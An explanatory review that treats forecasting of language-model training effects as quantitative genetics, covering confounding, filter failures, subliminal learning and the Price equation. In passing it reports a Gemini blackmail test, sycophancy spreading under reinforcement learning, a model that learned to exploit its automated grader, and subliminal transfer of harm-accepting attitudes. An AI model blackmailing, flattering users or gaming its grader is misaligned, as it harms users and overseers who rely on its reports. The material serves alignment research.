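A simple search for shared words found relevant sentences for "himself" every time, so influence functions were far from the best method for that word. K-FAC, which omits the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent of the three approximations compared. Ignoring curvature gave the worst results.

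The scores may be right even when the share is low, because many of the other top-ranked sentences offered partial evidence. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. Dai and colleagues showed by retraining that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove their top-ranked sentences and retrain, so their figures cannot show how many of the apparent misses were real errors.

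For facts in Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Facts were also a difficult test because the model could often infer them without direct evidence. Removing the relevant sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the facts it covered only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

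Dai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the rankings are useful, because they measured what happened when the data changed and repeated the comparison across five models. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed for each size of training run. But both studies used small models and traits that particular kinds of sentence plausibly teach, and neither compared the predicted size of a change with the actual size.

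## Confounding between data and behaviour

A developer forecasts the effect of a new mixture by adding up the estimated effects of many data groups. Human geneticists add up the estimated effects of gene variants in the same way, and for several years they drew wrong conclusions from their sums for height.

### A false signal of selection for height

From 2012 onwards, several groups of geneticists reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. Their evidence was the polygenic score, which for a population is

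Z = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + βₘpₘ

where each β is a variant's estimated effect on height and each p is how common the variant is. Average scores rose from south to north by more than chance could explain. Most of the estimated effects came from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 studies of 253,288 people.

Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, and Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, then repeated the calculation with effects from UK Biobank, a single large study of people in Britain. Both found that the trend largely disappeared. Yet the variants' effects in GIANT and UK Biobank are very similar, with a genetic correlation that Sohail and colleagues estimated at 0.94.

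The explanation is population stratification, confounding that arises when ancestry and environment vary together. If northern Europeans were taller only because of their diet, any variant more common in the north would appear to raise height slightly. GIANT's member studies corrected for ancestry, but some were too small to do it well.

Such small errors can add up. In an invented example, 1,700 variants each truly change height by 1 mm per copy, upwards or downwards at random, and each differs in frequency by 5 percentage points between north and south. People carry two copies, so each variant shifts the difference between the regions' scores by 0.1 mm. Most of these shifts cancel, leaving a typical total of about 4 mm (0.1 × √1,700) in either direction. If the estimated effects are biased by 0.1 mm per copy in favour of whichever version is more common in the north, each variant adds only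 0.01 mm of error, but the errors all point the same way and total 17 mm. The biased effects would still correlate with the true ones at 0.995.

Weakly associated variants are the most vulnerable to confounding, because there are many of them and their true effects are small. Sohail and colleagues measured how much scores differ among 19 European populations, using a statistic that should be about 18 if only random drift has acted.

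| Variants in the score | Effects from GIANT | Effects from UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| All with at least weak evidence (p < 0.01) | 1,100 | 64 |
| Only those with very strong evidence (p < 5 in 100 million) | 48 | 33 |

The remaining excess disappeared when Sohail and colleagues estimated the effects by comparing siblings within UK Biobank. Chance alone determines which sibling inherits a given variant, so the comparison works like a randomised experiment. Some evidence of recent selection within Britain remained among the strongest variants, though they are cautious about it.

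An earlier sibling study, with about 17,500 pairs, had seemed to confirm the trend across Europe. In 2018 the team that ran it found that a software bug had left ancestry uncorrected in their released estimates. Berg and colleagues had noticed that, oddly, the evolutionarily older version appeared to make people taller for 1,201 of the 1,642 variants in those estimates. In the corrected data the split was almost even, and the trend was gone. A good design therefore protects against confounding only if the software implements it correctly.

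The choice of participants mattered more than statistical correction. The trend did not return when Berg and colleagues removed the ancestry correction from an analysis of people with British ancestry, but Sohail and colleagues saw the same kind of bias as in GIANT when they removed it from an analysis of all UK Biobank participants. The LD score method also failed to rule out confounding, although it had seemed to do so. Berg and colleagues found larger frequency differences between populations at variants with high LD scores, so confounding can look like a real effect under this method.

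### Model developers as populations

Suppose a researcher collects 60 published models and regresses their sycophancy rates on the composition of their training data. Models from one developer tend to share web filters, fine-tuning recipes and human raters as well as data sources. If one developer's raters reward flattery, every data source this developer favours will appear to increase sycophancy slightly. Each error may be too small to notice, but the errors add up in a forecast for a new mixture that resembles this developer's.

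The best remedy is still to assign mixtures at random. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the biological equivalent, the common-garden experiment. Researchers raise different strains under identical or randomised conditions, so any systematic difference between the strains must be genetic.

An alternative that takes less compute is to train a matched pair of models, which have the same starting checkpoint, recipe and seed but differ in one data group. Comparing the two models controls for everything they share, just as comparing siblings controls for their shared family background.

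Researchers who have estimates from a survey of models can check them for confounding using a method from Berg and colleagues. For each genetic variant, Berg and colleagues compared the difference between its estimated effects in GIANT and UK Biobank with the difference between its frequencies in British and Tuscan populations. The two differences were correlated, though the frequency differences explained only 6% of the variance in the effect differences. Researchers could likewise remeasure the effects of a few dozen data groups in a randomised experiment and see whether the survey's errors are largest for the groups whose share of the training data differs most between developers.

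### A sign that reverses

AlignmentForecastBench, the benchmark of fine-tuned models described earlier, contains a small case of the same problem. Chen and colleagues compared how often each model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning with whether the failure mode later emerged. Across all the data, failure modes emerged more often when the starting rate was higher. Within a single failure mode, the relationship reversed, and the runs in which misbehaviour emerged had slightly lower starting rates.

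The failure mode is the confounder because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others both before and after fine-tuning. Pooling them therefore makes the starting rate look like a risk factor. Pooling can also make a forecaster look more skilful. A forecaster who knew only how often each failure mode usually emerges would rank a case of emergence above a case without it about 71% of the time over the whole test set. Within one failure mode, the figure would be 50%, because every dataset would get the same forecast.

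Chen and colleagues caution that the negative relationship between starting rate and emergence is largely mechanical, because they define emergence as a gain over the starting rate. The relationship therefore doesn't show that a higher starting rate protects a model. Suppose two models both give misaligned answers 10% of the time after fine-tuning, but one started at 2% and the other at 6%. Their gains are 8 and 4 points, so with a threshold of 5 points, the failure mode emerges only in the model that started lower. Measurement error strengthens the negative relationship, because a starting rate that is too low by chance makes the gain too large.

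The relationship is also weak. It was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09) once the regression accounted for many outcomes coming from the same dataset. A fairer analysis would compare final rates within each failure mode and measure the starting rate on a separate set of questions.

### Accidental links in fine-tuning data

Linkage can lead a genome-wide association study (GWAS) to identify the wrong variant as causal, but it doesn't change which variant affects the trait. In language models, an accidental correlation in the training data can affect behaviour because the model may learn it.

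Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour but also containing incidental features of wording and format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose fine-tuning data are public. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in those data, and 85% of the occurrences are in one coding dataset. The finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with computer code.

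A tool called TURF traces such behaviours to the training data. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. Given a strange answer from the finished model, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts which features their prompts share. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 descriptions were of answers to prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary.

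This count is an association, like a hit in a GWAS, and the vocabulary could simply be correlated with another feature of the coding dataset that causes the behaviour. A better test is to change the feature and leave the rest of the prompt alone. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of answers use a Python algebra package that the finished model cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it often invented the package's output.

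The most direct evidence comes from retraining. Tülu 3 is trained to reject false premises on a dataset of about 11,000 prompts, and about 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent. The model learned to object to the form of the question. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these 250 examples and of similar questions with true premises. Removing false-premise examples or adding true-premise ones made the model reject fewer true claims, and it still rejected over 90% of the false ones in every case. Leaving out the larger dataset around the 250 examples also lowered the rate at which the model rejected true claims, so those examples were not the only cause.

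A developer can break the correlation by removing the examples that contain it or by adding examples that balance it. Removal works if few other examples contain the same correlation. With balancing examples, the model still learns the useful behaviour and also learns where it doesn't apply, but the developer has to know which feature to balance. Developers could look for such features before training by checking which words and formats are concentrated in a single dataset.

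Commercial models show similar behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" but never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can test whether an accidental link in the data is responsible.

### The largest estimates are too large

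A developer who estimates many effects and acts on the largest estimates will usually get smaller effects than expected. An estimate can rank near the top because the true effect is large or because error inflated it, so the largest estimates tend to be too large. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Berg and colleagues took the variants most strongly associated with height in GIANT and found that their estimated effects tended to be smaller in UK Biobank.

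In the earlier corpus of 1,000 data groups, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and the estimates correlated with them at 0.3. If the estimates are the true effects plus independent noise, their standard deviation is 0.05 / 0.3, or 0.167 points. The 50 groups with the highest estimates then average 2.063 standard deviations, or 0.344 points, so a developer who adds up their estimates would forecast a fall of 17 points. The actual fall is 1.5 points, so the forecast is about 11 times too high, even though the ranking was useful.

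One correction is to shrink every estimate towards zero. If the effects and errors follow bell curves, the right multiplier is the square of the accuracy, here 0.09, and 0.09 × 17.2 gives the correct 1.5 points. But the developer rarely knows the accuracy, so measuring again is safer. After choosing the 50 groups, the developer can train new models with and without them, using new seeds and new test questions. The noise in this second measurement did not affect which groups were chosen, so it does not inflate the result.

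Berg and colleagues point out that if researchers pick variants from a confounded study and re-estimate their effects in a clean one, the list can still favour variants that align with the confounder. In the same way, a list of suspect data groups taken from a survey of models will favour groups that distinguish one developer from another. Re-estimation would then give the correct effects of those groups, but it would not measure the groups that the survey missed.

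### Effects measured in one model and used in another

Polygenic scores lose accuracy in people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study, as the height variants did. Kleman and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in linkage. Accidental links between features of training data may likewise not hold in another corpus. For example, a quality filter that works because bad advice tends to be badly spelled will fail on a corpus where bad advice is spelled correctly.

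The influence scores of single examples transferred poorly between models, but accidental links seem to carry over better, at least in direction. Murray and colleagues measured three such links in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Every version had learned all three to a significant extent, though their strength varied without an obvious pattern. Later preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some links and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple rule to predict which.

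Adjusting the estimates afterwards risks removing real effects. Geneticists sometimes calibrate polygenic scores by subtracting the part that ancestry predicts. Kleman and colleagues show that this removes all differences between groups in a score for skin pigmentation, even though the genetic differences are real. Subtracting each model family's average sycophancy would likewise remove the effect of any data that the whole family shares. A few new runs on the target model would be more informative.

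### Why filters failed on Gemini's data

Filtering relies on the assumption that the examples that display a behaviour are the ones that cause it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this assumption on Gemini in 2026, after finding that supervised fine-tuning was a good place to look for the sources of the model's behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment in which pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no reinforcement learning. Their results closely matched those of the released models on tests that included ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks and refusal of harmful requests. The post does not claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Readers suggested that the results matched because Google's later safety training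 has little effect. One also asked how the pretrained models would have scored without SFT, which the post does not report.

If fine-tuning data cause these behaviours, filtering the data ought to remove them, but the team found that it often barely helped. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates three traits:

- **Negative emotion:** the intensity of distress, scored from 0 to 10, when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.
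- **Date confusion:** how often the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** how often the model resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

Olmo 3's fine-tuning did not produce these traits, so the team swapped parts of the two training processes to see which part mattered. They kept the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data and varied the answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote a new set. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. The models that wrote the answers are called teachers, and the model trained on those answers is called the student.

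Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, and largely disappeared when the student was trained on the original answers instead. The prompts and the student were the same in both cases, so the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then had little effect.

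Next, the team mixed Gemini's answers with the original ones at random. Date confusion rose smoothly and almost linearly with Gemini's share. Blackmail was noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce it. On this evidence, date confusion looks like an additive trait.

More targeted exchanges gave a different picture. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentions a date. The team exchanged or dropped only those prompts. The results, simplified to whether the student was confused about the date, were:

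| The 734 prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Gemini's answers | Original answers | Yes |
| Original answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Original answers | Original answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Original answers | No |

When the 734 prompts are in the data, their answers determine the outcome and the answers to the other 9,266 hardly matter. The other answers determine it only once the 734 are removed. This is a strong interaction, because in an additive model, changing the teacher for the other prompts would have the same effect whether or not the 734 were present.

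It also explains why the random mixtures were misleading. A random mixture changes the answers about dates in proportion to all the others, so it cannot separate their effects. Such an experiment can produce nearly straight lines even when the groups inside the mixture interact strongly.

The difference between dropping and replacing answers matters most to a developer. A filter that removes Gemini's confused answers about dates leaves the student with no examples of how to handle them, so it generalises from the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacing the confused answers gives the student examples of the right behaviour. Murray and colleagues had more success with removal, perhaps because few of Tülu 3's other examples encouraged the model to reject true inventions.

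Blackmail followed the same pattern for 540 prompts in which one of the answers involves role-play. Google DeepMind thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that the student picks up this readiness. Almost every other exchange of answers the team tried also changed the blackmail rate. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, raised it. However, the low rate with the original answers partly reflects lower ability, because students trained on them noticed less often that blackmail was possible.

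### The teacher as the cause

These results suggest that the individual example is often the wrong unit of analysis. Every answer from one teacher carries some of that teacher's habits, just as every part of a person's genome carries traces of their ancestry. A method that scores examples one at a time will find the examples where a habit is visible but miss the thousands where it is not.

Two earlier results fit this account. In Olmo 2, removing whole source models worked better than removing the top-ranked examples. In Olmo 3, where the influential examples contrast one model's answers with another's, swapping the labels worked but dropping examples did not.

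The extreme case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher to love cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
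4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes generates text saying that it loves cats. No filter based on meaning could have caught this, because the training sequences contain no words. A few tokens seem to account for most of the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would generate different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removes the effect.

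Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model instead of training all its parameters, and the effect depends on the add-on's size. The rate at which the model preferred wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but was lower with smaller and larger ones. It fell back to about 13% when the test left out the standard opening instruction used in training. When the researchers trained all the parameters, subliminal learning disappeared.

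Google DeepMind considered whether subliminal learning could explain why the filters failed, and took its results as evidence against this. Subliminal learning works most reliably when teacher and student start from the same base model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not. The students' rates were also lower than the teacher's for date confusion and higher for blackmail. But a shared base model may not be essential. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as Olmo 3's do.

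In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence on teachers. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios where a goal conflicted with human safety, one to accept harm and the other to avoid it. In a separate test of such conflicts, the first avoided harm in 25% of cases and the second in 56%. Both teachers then answered ordinary science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all their teachers had answered correctly. This gave a matched-pair design, in which the two sets of training data had identical questions and only correct answers, and differed only in the teacher.

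Students from other model families still resembled their teachers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. To find which part of the text transmitted the difference, Tang and Yen excluded the divergence tokens, about 2% of the text, and compared the result with excluding the same number of other tokens chosen at random.

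| Tokens excluded from training | Gap between Qwen2.5 students | Gap between Granite 4.1 students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

The divergence tokens are mostly ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather", in certain places, so a human reader would not notice them. They account for much of the gap, but not all. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference between the teachers, and sometimes introduced an additional shift.

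The differences between students were smaller when the teachers were versions of Mistral Small, and they almost vanished for Granite. The teachers' attitudes also did not consistently shift the students' refusal of harmful requests. Transfer was also limited in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), where students picked up broad properties from their teachers' text but little of a backdoor that needed a trigger. Transferring one trait may also transfer others. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with one favourite colour often made its students favour similar colours as well.

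A comparison of teachers can itself be confounded, because teachers differ in style as well as in attitude. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that simple word counts perfectly separated a biased teacher's text from the original model's. The biased teacher wrote plans of 9 to 14 words, while the original model wrote about 65. The study also included control teachers that wrote in the same short style without the bias. Their students stayed close to normal, so style alone does not explain the bias in the biased teacher's students. The paper suggests that there "may be nothing to localize" in the text, because imitating a teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviours that do not appear in the text.

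Developers who want to predict the effect of reweighting should therefore record which model wrote each answer and put answers from different teachers in different data groups. They can also measure the trait in the teacher before training. In Google DeepMind's experiments, students of teachers with higher rates of date confusion or blackmail tended to have higher rates themselves, though the teacher's rate did not predict the size of the effect. These precautions, however, cover only models that write the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers still acquired a hidden preference from the model that scored them.

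## Selection of traits by reinforcement learning and self-training

In reinforcement learning, developers choose the prompts and the scoring rule, but the model generates the answers it learns from. Self-training is similar, except that the model learns to imitate the best of its own answers, which a judge model usually selects. In both methods, the population is the pool of answers the model could give. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that gain probability show more of it than average. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency, expresses this relationship exactly.

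### The Price equation

Let pᵢ be the probability of output i before a training step and sᵢ its trait score, for example, 1 if the output is sycophantic and 0 if not. The trait φ is the average score, Σpᵢsᵢ. After the step, the probability is pᵢ′ and the score is sᵢ′. Let ωᵢ = pᵢ′ / pᵢ, the factor by which the step multiplies the output's probability.

1. By definition, Δφ = Σpᵢ′sᵢ′ − Σpᵢsᵢ.
2. Replacing pᵢ′ with pᵢωᵢ gives Δφ = Σpᵢωᵢsᵢ′ − Σpᵢsᵢ.
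3. Writing sᵢ′ as sᵢ + Δsᵢ gives Δφ = Σpᵢωᵢsᵢ − Σpᵢsᵢ + ΣpᵢωᵢΔsᵢ.
4. The new probabilities sum to one, so the average of ω is 1. The first two terms are therefore the average of the product ωs minus the product of the two averages, which is the definition of a covariance.

The result is

Δφ = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

where E is an average over the old probabilities. The first term is selection. It is positive when the outputs that gained probability had above-average scores. The second term is transmission, the change in the scores of the outputs themselves. The equation holds for any training method, provided that no output starts with a probability of exactly zero.

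Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The trait of interest is praise for the user.

| Answer | Praise score | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with praise | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Correct, without praise | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, with praise | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
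| Wrong, without praise | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The average of ωs is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.50. Subtracting the average score of 0.40 gives a selection term of 0.10. Praise rises from 40% to 50% of answers, even though the reward does not depend on it, because 60% of the correct answers contain praise and only 20% of the wrong ones do. If training eliminated the wrong answers without changing the ratio of correct answers with praise to those without, praise would stop rising at 60%.

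The transmission term is zero here because the praise score of a given text stays the same. It can be nonzero when the score is a reading of the model's internal activity. If the step also lowered that reading from 1 to 0.9 for both answers with praise, the transmission term would be (0.45 + 0.05) × (−0.1) = −0.05. The measured trait would then rise by only 0.05, although the model would praise users just as often as it would if the reading had stayed at 1.

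In breeding, transmission usually matters a great deal. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) identifies the selection term with the selection differential S. In the earlier sheep example, S was 1 kg of wool but the lambs exceeded the old average by only 0.3 kg, so the transmission term was −0.7 kg. The breeder's equation accounts for that loss by multiplying S by h². A text's score does not change in transmission, so it is like a trait with a heritability of one.

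The same paper splits the selection term into selection between groups and selection within them. If each prompt is a group, reinforcement learning can select only within groups, because it moves probability among the answers to a prompt but does not change how often the prompt occurs in a fixed test. The average of ω is therefore 1 for every prompt, and the between-group part is zero. If a model always flatters people who ask about their poems and never flatters people who ask about algebra, its flattery varies widely overall, but selection among answers to the same prompt cannot act on that variation.

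### Traits that hitchhike on reward

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if selection changes it even though the reward does not target it. Their experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

The first experiment simulated 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. A hidden quality determined each answer's chance of a reward. The trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. As expected, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

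They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Except in a control condition, each question came with a user's hint, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. They ran each condition with three seeds and 100 updates, and measured sycophancy as described earlier, on 512 test questions with wrong hints.

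| Accuracy of the hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The questions had four options, so a random hint would be right 25% of the time. Sycophancy became established only where following the hint earned more reward than guessing. Agreeing with the user was itself a way to earn reward in those conditions, so this is an imperfect example of hitchhiking, and the simulation is a purer one. Under the same reward and equally accurate hints, some seeds produced almost completely sycophantic models and others did not, so even a perfect forecast of the average could be far off for a single run.

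To apply the Price equation, the researchers sampled answers before each update, calculated how much the update changed each answer's probability, and added up the resulting covariances. At the end of training, the total, averaged over seeds, was within 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy in every condition, on a scale where a model that follows every wrong hint scores about 1.

A second experiment tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The researchers chose 15 of the 32,768 features found by a sparse autoencoder: the five most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated and five with almost no correlation. They read the features from the twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same feature values and the transmission term was zero. The predicted and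 observed changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02.

Soubki and colleagues draw a comparison with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. A correlated response like this requires the foxes' traits to share genes, or to have genes that are inherited together, whereas two features of a model's answers need only tend to occur in the same text. Developers are therefore better placed than Belyaev was, because they can sample answers before training and see which features accompany high reward.

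### From accounting to forecasting

The agreement of 0.016 and the correlation of 0.98 do not measure forecasting accuracy, because calculating ω requires the probability of each answer under the updated model, and anyone who has that model can simply give it the test. The Price equation is also true by definition, so close agreement confirms that the researchers sampled enough answers but does not test a theory of how training works. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism.

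A forecast needs a closure, an extra assumption that gives the future values of ω from quantities that can be measured now. The experiment on internal features suggests that such an assumption might use a feature's correlation with reward before training, which generally predicted the direction the feature would move but not how far. Most of the movement happened within the first three to five steps, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

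GRPO makes a simple closure easy to write down. It gives each answer an advantage A, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a small training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + cA, where c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The selection term becomes

Δφ ≈ c × Cov(A, s) = c × (correlation of reward and trait) × (spread of the trait)

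In the four-answer example, the correct answers have a total probability of 0.5, so A is +1 or −1 and c is 0.5. The correlation is 0.41 and the standard deviation of the praise score is 0.49. Multiplying these two values by c gives 0.10 again, without using the updated probabilities.

The closure can also be used to estimate how large a penalty would stop a hitchhiker. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λs from the reward, where s is the score for the unwanted trait. In the example, the covariance of praise with the new reward is zero when λ is about 0.42, so the next step would leave the rate of praise unchanged. This penalised reward is a selection index applied to answers instead of data groups. Using it requires a reliable detector of praise, and the right value of λ changes as the mix of answers changes.

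Training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, an effect the simple closure leaves out. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a fuller equation in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to its current value, at a rate that depends on the rewards of every answer whose training affects it. This equation is more realistic, but measuring all the cross-effects in a large model would be much harder than measuring one correlation.

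The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an AI company, used a simple closure on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. If the trait is the reward itself, its correlation with reward is 1, so each step should raise the reward by a constant c times the spread of rewards within a group. The team fitted c on one completed run and used it to predict how much reward other runs would gain. Across 318 runs, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. As with influence functions, a high correlation does not guarantee that the predicted sizes are right.

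For particular behaviours, the team used an equation from population genetics. Suppose a share π of the answers show a behaviour, and their rewards average g standard deviations higher than those of the other answers.

1. Advantages average zero within a group, so the answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − π) and the others have −gπ.
2. Training is assumed to raise the log-weight of each kind of answer by a constant k times its share times its average advantage. The behaviour gains kgπ(1 − π), and the alternative loses the same amount.
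3. The log-odds of the behaviour, log(π / (1 − π)), therefore rise by 2kgπ(1 − π) per step.

Training can reinforce a behaviour only in answers that show it, so the rate at which the behaviour's log-odds rise depends on how common it already is. For the same advantage in reward, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 20% of answers rise about eight times as fast as those of a behaviour found in 2%. In the standard genetic model, by contrast, the log-odds of a favoured variant rise at a constant rate, however rare it is. A small change in the fine-tuning data that makes a bad habit slightly more common could therefore have a much larger effect after reinforcement learning.

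Reflection measured π and g from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning began. From these measurements, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and Reflection used the predictions to reduce formulaic templates and needless formatting. The evidence is weaker for misbehaviours than for reward, because it mostly concerns the direction of change. Reflection also found that behaviour before reinforcement learning is informative, but that its frequency can change dramatically afterwards. Google DeepMind found less change in Gemini, so how much weight a developer should put on fine-tuning data probably depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

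Beam's training also illustrates the need for variation. The model rarely admitted that it did not know a fact, so reinforcement learning would have had few such admissions to reward. The team first fine-tuned it on examples in which about two thirds of the answers declined to guess. For reinforcement learning, they discarded questions on which all 16 sampled answers earned the same reward. Training also produced an unwanted correlated response. After practising tasks that required asking users for missing information, the model asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation until the team penalised them.

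### Forecasting a self-training loop

An independent researcher has tested a similar forecast over several rounds of self-training. The experiment used two models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The researcher first fine-tuned them to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, then put them through a loop:

1. The model writes six candidate answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compares each candidate with an alternative answer and keeps the two it likes best.
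3. The model trains on the answers the judge kept.
4. A separate set of prompts measures the trait before the next round.

For gambling, the trait was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was how insecure the model's self-described coding habits were, scored from 0 to 1.

The forecast multiplies the trait's standard deviation among the candidates for a prompt (the spread) by the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait (the agreement). The product estimates how far the kept answers will differ from the average candidate. If the candidates average 0.30, with a spread of 0.40 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average 0.50. The formula omits selection intensity because the best two of six draws from a normal distribution average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to one. Across 367 rounds, the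 product explained 80% of the variance in the actual differences.

The forecast then assumes that training moves the model all the way to the average of the kept answers, as if heritability were one. Its average error in predicting the next round's value was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The improvement is useful but modest, since the value changed little in many single rounds.

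The advantage was much larger over whole runs. Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher applied the rule repeatedly and predicted each run's final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error grew only slightly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Unlike the calculations with the Price equation, these forecasts did not use the later models. But assuming no change is an easy baseline to beat when a judge clearly favours moving the trait in one direction. A tougher comparison would be a rule that uses only the direction of the judge's preference and a typical amount of movement.

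The researcher also added random error at three points, to represent the limited number of test answers, the judge's imperfect choices and the imprecision of training. The simulated runs varied about as much as the real ones. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the final values contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

Two further trials directly changed the quantities in the forecast. In one, a model's candidate answers had become so alike that the judge's choices no longer shifted the trait. Adding answers from the original model restored the variation, and the trait began to shift again. In the other, a model had drifted almost to the top of the risk scale, and a judge that always chose the least risky answer brought it back down. Both results were consistent with the formula, though each trial was run only once.

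Most of the remaining error came from changes in the agreement between the judge's preferences and the trait. This agreement depends on the set of answers the judge sees, and training keeps changing that set. In one group of runs that differed only in their seed, the trait rose in some runs and fell in others because of this drift, which a forecast that assumes fixed agreement cannot predict. The experiment covered only two small models, two traits and loops of a few rounds, and the training was ordinary fine-tuning on selected answers.

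Reflection's experience suggests that the drift also occurs in larger models. Human raters of Beam's early versions cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the question. As the model improved, they cared less about this and more about whether the answer stayed focused. The first version of the conversational training improved for a while and then collapsed, because the model had learned to exploit the automated grader. The team therefore collected new human ratings every two weeks, which in the forecast's terms meant measuring agreement again before relying on it.

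### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

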